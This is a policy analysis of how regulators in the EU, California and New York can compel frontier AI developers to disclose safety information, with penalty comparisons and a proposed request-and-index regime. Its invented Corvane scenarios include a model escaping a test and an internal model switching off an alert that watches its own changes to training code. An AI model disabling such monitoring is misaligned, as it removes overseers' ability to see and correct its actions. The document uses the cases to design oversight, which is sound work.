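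Sharing confidential information with other governments creates more copies to protect. Article 78 allows the Commission to give such information to a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the Commission could not send Australian officials a developer's confidential documents about the break-in at their Medicare portal. The article does not limit the Commission's powers to issue warnings, so the Commission could probably tell them that an attack had happened without passing on the logs. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A foreign regulator that receives only a warning still has to get the details from the developer, and American export controls could prevent the developer from supplying some of them.

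## What happens to a developer that refuses or misleads

A developer that breaks a promise to keep a government informed may pay nothing. If it breaks a statutory duty, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Broken promises and false statements

A developer that breaks a promise that isn't legally binding usually faces embarrassment, and only if somebody finds out. When asked whether the White House accord of September 2026 was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

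The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce some public promises because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose Corvane, the invented company whose model escaped from a test, had advertised that it reported every serious safety problem to the government. If Corvane then hid the escape, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived customers who cared about safety.

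A promise in a private letter to officials is harder to enforce because no customer relied on it. Vague wording such as "as appropriate" can also protect a company that made a public promise.

Even when the FTC proves deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order against the company and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

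Lying to a federal agency is a crime, whether or not the company had to speak to the agency. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement about a material fact in a federal matter faces up to five years in prison, even if the statement was not under oath. If Corvane's head of safety told the US testing institute that no model had ever escaped, knowing that one had, prosecutors could bring charges.

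Saying nothing is much safer than lying because, although the same law covers concealment, prosecutors generally have to show that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company with no reporting duty to tell officials nothing rather than risk giving an incomplete account. The law covers only US federal matters, so it would not normally apply to a false answer to the European Commission.

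### The FTC inquiry and California's lawsuit

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. Its 14 October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents on incidents and safeguards. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI also focused on the company's advertising and public statements, according to FKKS's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*.

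The FTC takes an interest in marketing because it can examine whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them but does not supervise the safety of AI models. If a company ignores one of its demands, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) also reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic was seeking investors for its stock market listing that day, and warned them that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that by 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or a date for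 the testimony.

The Trump administration also announced in October that AI companies must notify it of incidents immediately. The order came from its Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs. It is unclear which statute, if any, would let the government punish a company for ignoring the order.

California has gone further than the FTC. In August its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The lawsuit accuses it of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's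 office and will continue to share information.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither depends on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he challenges. Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 penalty, but the state would first have to win.

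### Making a promise binding in the EU

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

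For example, Corvane could offer to run its hacking tests on isolated machines and to tell the AI Office within 72 hours whenever a model escaped from them. The first commitment would reduce the risk directly, and the second would help officials check whether the isolation was working. A general promise to keep officials informed would fit Article 93 less well, because it covers only measures that address a systemic risk.

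If Corvane later broke the commitments, Article 6 of the implementing regulation would let the European Commission reopen a case it had closed. The Commission can also reopen a case if its decision to close it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly.

Reopening a case does not by itself lead to a fine. The Act's list of offences includes failing to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested" under Article 93, but does not expressly mention breaking a commitment that the company offered. Corvane could argue that the Commission still had to prove an original breach. EU competition law is clearer, since it lets the Commission fine a company just for breaking a binding commitment. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million because it had stopped offering some Windows users the choice of web browser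 it had promised.

### Fines for breaking a statutory duty

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

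- It broke the Act's relevant rules.
- It failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.
- It failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Refusing to answer and giving a misleading answer carry the same maximum fine. A company can also be fined for an honest mistake if it failed to take reasonable care. All the questions that the AI Office sent in August 2026 carried the risk of such a fine, although a company could still dispute whether the Act covers a test that it ran before release.

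SB 53 and the RAISE Act set much lower maximum penalties. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations are failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow its own safety framework. A statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

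New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 had set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
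| Refusing a regulator's request for documents | Covered | No such duty | No such duty |
| Misleading statements | Any incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request, if intentional or negligent | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Who imposes the penalty | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues |

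Both state laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue.

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. In setting the amount, it considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

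In an emergency, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the European market. It needs initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Such an order could frighten a developer about to release its main product more than a fine would. But a refusal to hand over documents would not justify an order by itself, because the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk, perhaps without the documents that would prove it.

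Time limits matter most when a developer lies and nobody suspects it. The five-year period for imposing a fine normally starts on the day of the breach. Officials can restart it by investigating, but they have no reason to investigate an answer they believe. For a continuing breach, the period starts only when the breach ends. This rule probably covers a developer that is still refusing to hand over a document. It is less clear whether a false answer that the developer never corrects is a continuing breach or a single event.

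### Whether it pays to withhold a document

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion is deciding whether to withhold a damaging document and estimates a 5% chance of being caught. The AI Act's maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, so the expected fine is €60 million. Under a $1 million cap, the expected fine is $50,000, which is less than the company might spend on legal advice about the decision.

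The calculation leaves out what the developer would gain. Suppose the document would lead officials to delay a release, costing the developer €300 million in profit. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum fine, withholding the document would make financial sense unless the chance of being caught were above 25%. Under the $1 million cap, withholding it would make financial sense even if the developer were certain to be caught.

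Handing over the document could also expose the developer to a second fine if the document proves that the developer broke another rule. The developer would be weighing a likely penalty now against a small chance of a larger one later. This is a weakness of setting the same 3% maximum for the original breach and for hiding it.

Other omissions make concealment look cheaper than it is. Customers might leave after a scandal, and people harmed by the model might use the document in court. Repeating a misleading answer could also count as several violations. Eight false quarterly summaries in California, for instance, could cost up to $8 million, although that would still be trivial for this developer.

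The 5% is also invented, and a company would struggle to estimate the real figure. An employee might report the concealment years later, or a customer might notice that the official account doesn't match what the model does. According to Mondaq, businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a well-supported complaint could lead to a formal request. The managers who decide whether to withhold a document also would not pay the fine themselves, and one whose bonus depends on the release date may care much less about a 5% risk to the company than its shareholders would.

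### What regulators have charged for bad answers

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services by automatic means. It said this in its merger notification form and again in reply to a request for information. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

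In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during the review of its merger with WhatsApp. The company said its errors were not intentional, and the Commission reduced the fine because Facebook had cooperated. The merger, which Facebook had announced at a price of $19 billion, remained approved.

EU merger law allowed a fine of up to 1% of turnover for each of the two answers. Facebook paid about 0.44% of its 2016 revenue of about €25 billion, less than a quarter of the maximum. At the same percentage, the developer with €40 billion in turnover would pay €176 million, and its expected cost at a 5% chance of being caught would fall from €60 million to €8.8 million.

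Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for giving it inaccurate data about parental controls. Ofcom had asked how many people used the controls, for a report on how video platforms protect children. TikTok replied in September 2023, told Ofcom in December that the figures were wrong, and did not provide accurate ones until March 2024. Ofcom had to leave the information out of its report. It found that TikTok had too few checks on its data and had been slow to admit the error. The fine included a 30% discount for settling the case.

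AI developers' failures will probably often resemble TikTok's mistake more than Facebook's. A company may send a regulator unchecked figures without intending to deceive anyone. A penalty for negligence gives the company a reason to check them, but it may also discourage the company from admitting an error later, unless the regulator is more lenient with companies that correct themselves.

Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board, for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue figures, and 4chan openly refused to answer. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days while it continued to refuse, for a maximum of £26,000. The company's lawyers said it would not pay.

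These cases offer limited evidence on deterrence because they involve only companies whose failures came to light, and those failures were easy to discover. WhatsApp announced the feature itself, TikTok reported its own error, and 4chan's failure to reply was obvious. No regulator had to uncover a hidden lie, so the cases don't show how many such lies succeed. They do suggest that the maximum penalty in a statute is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

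Daily penalties suit an open refusal like 4chan's because they grow until the company answers. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it does not specify when the Commission may impose them or set a maximum. In competition cases, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about €5.5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €40 billion.

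### Companies abroad and named managers

A regulator may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no property or staff in the regulator's country. American courts traditionally decline to collect penalties for foreign governments. 4chan and another American site, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech. Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a site, but 4chan would lose only its British users and income.

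Large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose, because they sell to businesses across Europe that cannot easily keep paying for a model the Commission has ordered off the market. The threat of such an order is weaker against a company that earns little in the EU or releases its model's weights for anyone to download. A developer's home government might also take its side, or forbid it to supply the information, as the American export controls on Mythos 5 briefly threatened to do.

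Britain's Online Safety Act can also make individual managers criminally liable. When Ofcom demands information from an online service, it may require the company to name a senior manager who can make sure the answer is right. If the company then commits an offence, for example by knowingly giving false information, the manager may be guilty too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

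This puts the person who signs the answer at personal risk, when they would otherwise risk only the company's money. It also makes it harder to blame someone junior, such as the technical pilot in the Boeing case. If Corvane had to name its head of safety, that person would have a strong reason to check the test logs before the company told a regulator that nothing had escaped.

The AI Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. Its fines apply to the provider, not to its managers. If managers were personally liable, those who feared prison might let lawyers write every answer, and informal conversations with officials would probably become rarer. Personal liability would also have little effect on a manager who lives in San Francisco and never needs to visit the country that wants to prosecute.

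## How to design an on-request duty for frontier AI

A duty to answer requests can fail over small details. Corvane's engineers may have deleted the logs before the request arrives, or the company may search one team's files and miss another's. The AI Act leaves some of these details to a voluntary code and doesn't address others. Lawmakers who wanted a stronger duty would have nine main choices to make.

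| Choice | Options, from light to strict | Main cost of the strict option | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large companies; everyone above a computing threshold | Small companies need staff to answer | A small developer of a dangerous model owes no answer |
| Models covered | Models on sale; also models that only staff use | Officials see unreleased products | Officials cannot ask about internal use |
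| Records | Whatever the company keeps; a fixed list; raw logs too | More material to protect from thieves | The evidence no longer exists |
| Index of documents | None; compiled on request; sent regularly | Set-up work, and titles that hint at secrets | Officials don't know a document exists |
| Grounds for a request | Suspicion of a breach; a link to a legal duty; any safety purpose | Speculative demands | Officials need proof before they can look for it |
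| Deadlines | Set case by case; fixed by urgency | Rushed answers | A dangerous model keeps running during negotiations |
| Signature | Anyone the company authorises; a named senior officer | Slower, more cautious answers | No senior person checks the answer |
| Corrections | Only when asked; whenever the company finds an error | Keeping track of old answers | Officials rely on an answer that has become false |
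| Next step after a doubtful answer | More letters; model tests; inspections and interviews | Disruption and a risk of leaks | Officials have no way to test the answer |

### Which developers and models to cover

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers. But they warn, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

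An on-request duty handles such growth better than standing reports do, because a company that never receives a request pays only for keeping records. Even that may be hard for a start-up. The Code already lets small signatories simplify their reports. A statute could similarly require every developer above the threshold to keep records and answer requests, but require only large ones to maintain an index. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced government body could also help developers make the disclosures.

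Developers of open-weight models can object that officials can download the model and test it themselves, and that the developer has no logs of what strangers do with it. These are good reasons to limit requests to records the developer holds, but not to exempt the developer entirely, because officials can't learn from downloaded weights what the model did in the months when only the developer's staff could use it.

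Lawmakers could make the duty apply to the company, whether or not it has put the model on the market. This would cover models used only internally and avoid the dispute over the AI Act's testing exemption. Companies will object that unreleased models are among their most valuable secrets, but officials could read the most sensitive files on site.

### Records and a document index

The Code sets retention periods of at least ten years for model documentation and five for records of serious incidents, but these don't clearly cover the raw logs of a model's everyday activity. Yet the Code's preamble warns that information about the lead-up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of it.

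Storage cost is a weak reason to delete text logs quickly. A developer running a million internal sessions a day, each producing 400 kilobytes of text, would generate 400 gigabytes a day, or 146 terabytes a year. At a rough cloud storage price of about two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year of logs would cost around $3,000 a month. The stronger objection is that the logs contain trade secrets and employees' conversations, which would make them attractive to thieves. One compromise is to keep raw logs for one year and records of alerts, permissions and approvals for five years. A notice from the regulator would stop deletion during an inquiry.

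Officials also need to know which records exist. The Code lets signatories leave some of their documentation scattered and compile it only when the AI Office asks, so the Office has no list to consult. A standing index would provide one. Each entry would give the document's reference number, type, date and planned deletion date, the model concerned and the team that holds the document, and could also include its digital fingerprint. The document itself would stay with the developer. EU institutions already keep public registers of their own documents under Regulation 1049/2001, with a reference number, a date and a subject or short description for each.

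Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of them, though they don't estimate the amount. An index would need the same inventory.

A company could make the index useless by giving documents vague titles such as "Weekly notes 14". To prevent this, lawmakers could require software to create an entry automatically whenever someone opens an incident ticket, runs a dangerous-capability test or changes a model's permissions, and to choose the title from a fixed list. Staff could still discuss a problem by telephone and write nothing down.

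### Grounds, deadlines and delivery

Developers worry that officials will search their files for anything that looks bad, so the law could require stronger grounds for more intrusive requests. Officials might only have to show that a request for test results or a list of permissions relates to a legal duty, but they might have to give specific written reasons before asking for raw logs or staff messages.

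The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already finished its analysis. A regulator can largely avoid this problem by setting separate deadlines for existing documents and new explanations. In an urgent case, it might give the company one working day to confirm that it has stopped deleting records, five to send existing documents and fifteen to explain them.

The European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation has useful rules on timing. Time limits start on the working day after the triggering event. Under Article 13, a provider can ask for an extension before the deadline if it gives reasons. The Commission considers whether those reasons are well supported and whether a delay could harm the investigation.

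Article 14 determines when an answer has arrived. Companies normally send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, unless the file is unusable, contains malware or has a signature that officials cannot verify. If there is such a problem, the Commission must tell the sender without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix it.

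Receipts should be automatic. Otherwise, a company could submit a document on time and still miss its deadline because an official acknowledged it a day late. The time allowed for replacing a broken file should be short, because a company could deliberately send one to gain time.

Article 14 also provides for sharing information in real time or near real time through a software interface. The Commission decides the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to propose another method. Such a feed would suit safety alerts from a model that is still running after a dangerous event. It should have an end date, because a permanent feed would amount to constant surveillance and produce more data than a small office could follow. The article covers only how to share the information, so the Commission would still need a power elsewhere in the Act to demand it.

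### Signatures, corrections and inspections

Article 91 requires someone with legal authority to supply the company's answer, but that person need not know much about the model. The Code of Practice offers better candidates to sign it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities that companies signing the Code must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Under the arrangement the Code presumes adequate, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. That executive would be a good choice to sign the answer, since a head of product has more to gain from a reassuring one. If a small company has nobody so independent, its chief executive could sign.

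The officer should also sign a statement of how the company searched, listing the teams, systems and dates it covered and anything it left out. An executive can't vouch for every line of a log, but can find out whether staff searched the right teams and systems.

Article 91 doesn't expressly require a provider to correct an answer later. In American federal lawsuits, by contrast, a party that learns that an earlier disclosure was materially wrong or incomplete must generally correct it. Answers can also go out of date, as Boeing's description of MCAS did when the software changed. The duty could require a developer to correct an answer within ten working days of learning of a material error or change, for as long as it uses the model. To encourage corrections, the regulator could reduce or waive the fine for an honest mistake that the developer reports itself.

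If answers remain insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it won't have to rely only on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But testing the model won't show who approved a change to its code. A new statute could let the regulator appoint a reviewer to check a sample of records. If the company obstructs the review, the statute could also let the regulator enter its offices and interview staff.

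### An invented request

Corvane's staff use an unreleased model to write training code. On Thursday 9 September, the model switches off an alert that warns engineers when the model changes that code. An engineer notices on 16 September, opens an incident ticket and turns the alert back on the next day. Corvane does not tell anyone outside the company.

On Monday 4 October an employee reports this through the regulator's anonymous channel. Officials look in Corvane's index and find three tickets from July to September under "monitoring failure". They decide to ask for all three, so that the request doesn't point to the employee. On Tuesday they order Corvane to stop deleting logs from that quarter, and on Wednesday 6 October they send a request with six main items:

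1. All three tickets, by index number.
2. Logs of every session in which the model changed training code or alerts in September.
3. The model's permissions on 1 September and every change since.
4. Staff messages about the three tickets.
5. The number of changes the model made to training code in September, and the share that a human expert reviewed.
6. An explanation of the cause, of Corvane's response and of whether the affected code has shaped any other model.

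The response period starts on Thursday 7 October. Corvane must confirm that day that deletion has stopped, send the existing documents in items 1 to 4 by 13 October, and answer items 5 and 6 by 27 October. Officials also set up a 30-day feed of the model's safety alerts.

On 12 October Corvane asks for another week to remove unrelated personal details from the messages. Officials extend the deadline for the messages to 20 October but refuse more time for the logs, because the model is still writing code. The other documents arrive on 13 October, signed by Corvane's chief risk officer. One archive won't open, and Corvane replaces it the next day.

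The logs begin on 11 September, but the index separately lists the model's logs from 9 and 10 September, held by the evaluation team. On Monday 18 October officials request that entry by number. Corvane sends the logs two days later and explains that only the training team had searched its files, which matches the signed search statement. These logs show that the alert went off two days earlier than recorded in the ticket.

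On 27 October Corvane reports that the model made 1,400 changes in September and that human experts reviewed 94% of them. The regulator appoints a reviewer, who picks 50 changes at random and finds a human review for only 38. If Corvane's figure were right, the chance of finding so few would be less than one in 10,000. Corvane discovers that its software had counted approvals by another AI model as human reviews. The risk officer corrects the figure to 77% on 12 November.

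Corvane removes the model's permission to change alerts and has people check the changes that no human had reviewed. The regulator closes the case on 10 December and publishes a one-page summary. The summary names the company, gives the dates of the event, the request and the closure, and describes the failed alert, the wrong figure and the repairs. It leaves out the code that disabled the alert, the model's design, the staff messages and the fact that an employee started the inquiry.

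### The same request without an index

Without the index, officials would have only the employee's message on which to base the request. They could ask for "all logs of the affected sessions", but Corvane's training team believed that the problem began on 11 September and would have sent the same incomplete logs. Officials would have no index entry for 9 and 10 September to compare them with. A careful official might read the search statement and wonder about other teams, but would be guessing when writing the follow-up letter.

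The request would also be riskier for the employee. Officials could no longer choose three tickets from a list, so they would have to describe the event they had heard about or ask for every monitoring failure in the quarter. The broader request would protect the employee better, but Corvane would then decide which events counted as monitoring failures.

Removing the record-keeping duty instead would let a developer delete relevant logs before the regulator requested them. If Corvane deleted logs after 14 days, the order of 5 October would preserve only those from 21 September onwards, by which time the alert was working again.

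### Three packages compared

Regulators could combine these tools in three ways. The lightest package includes only requests and a record-keeping duty. A mixed package adds the index, a quarterly summary of internal use and a brief notice within five days of a model disabling a safeguard or escaping its permitted environment, even if nobody is hurt. The fullest package also requires detailed reports on every internal model and near miss, and publication of redacted versions of those reports.

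| | Requests alone | Requests with a few standing reports | Full standing reports with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator hears of Corvane's alert | 4 October, if the employee writes | By 21 September | By 21 September |
| What it hears first | One employee's account | The model, the dates and the failed alert | The same, with a detailed report later |
| How it finds the missing logs | Probably doesn't | From the index | From the index, or from the report if Corvane searched properly |
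| When outsiders hear | When the case closes | When the case closes | When Corvane publishes its report |
| Main weakness | No tip, no request | An event may fall outside the definition | Too much to read, and more cautious writing |

Corvane's case favours the mixed package, partly because the definition happens to fit the event. If the model had tried to switch off the alert and failed, Corvane might not have sent a notice, and only the index or the quarterly summary could have pointed officials to the attempt.

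The Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary channels for near misses, would probably oppose even the short notice. But a duty to report a short list of specific events would produce far fewer trivial reports than a duty to report anything worrying. Companies also fear that a notice will count against them. The Code already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a statute could do the same.

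Lawmakers would need to choose carefully which events a notice duty lists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries, but it covers only incidents that AI models cause, not attacks on the models by outsiders. A notice duty with the same scope would not cover the theft of model weights.

Full reporting would be less burdensome if the length of each report depended on what had changed. Charnock and colleagues relay a proposal that a developer write a comprehensive report after a major jump in capability, but mostly reaffirm its previous safety argument when little has changed. They would still have the developer report any new use of a model for sensitive tasks. In Corvane's case, publication would have let other developers with similar review software check whether it also counted AI approvals as human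 ones. But Corvane's staff discovered the error only after an outside reviewer had checked the records, so its own report would probably have repeated the 94% figure.

Requests suit bulky or sensitive material that officials need only occasionally, such as raw logs, source code, staff messages and detailed explanations. Standing reports are better for short facts that officials wouldn't know to ask about, including incidents, new internal models, changes in those models' permissions and the share of the models' work that people review. Developers can publish their safety frameworks, general test results and summaries of training data, because these are useful to many people and give attackers little help.

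Small developers could send incident notices and answer requests without preparing quarterly summaries. Developers of open-weight models have less to lose from publishing technical details, since anyone can examine a released model. But they can't recall the weights after release, so a notice that the model disabled a safeguard in internal use is most valuable if it arrives before then.
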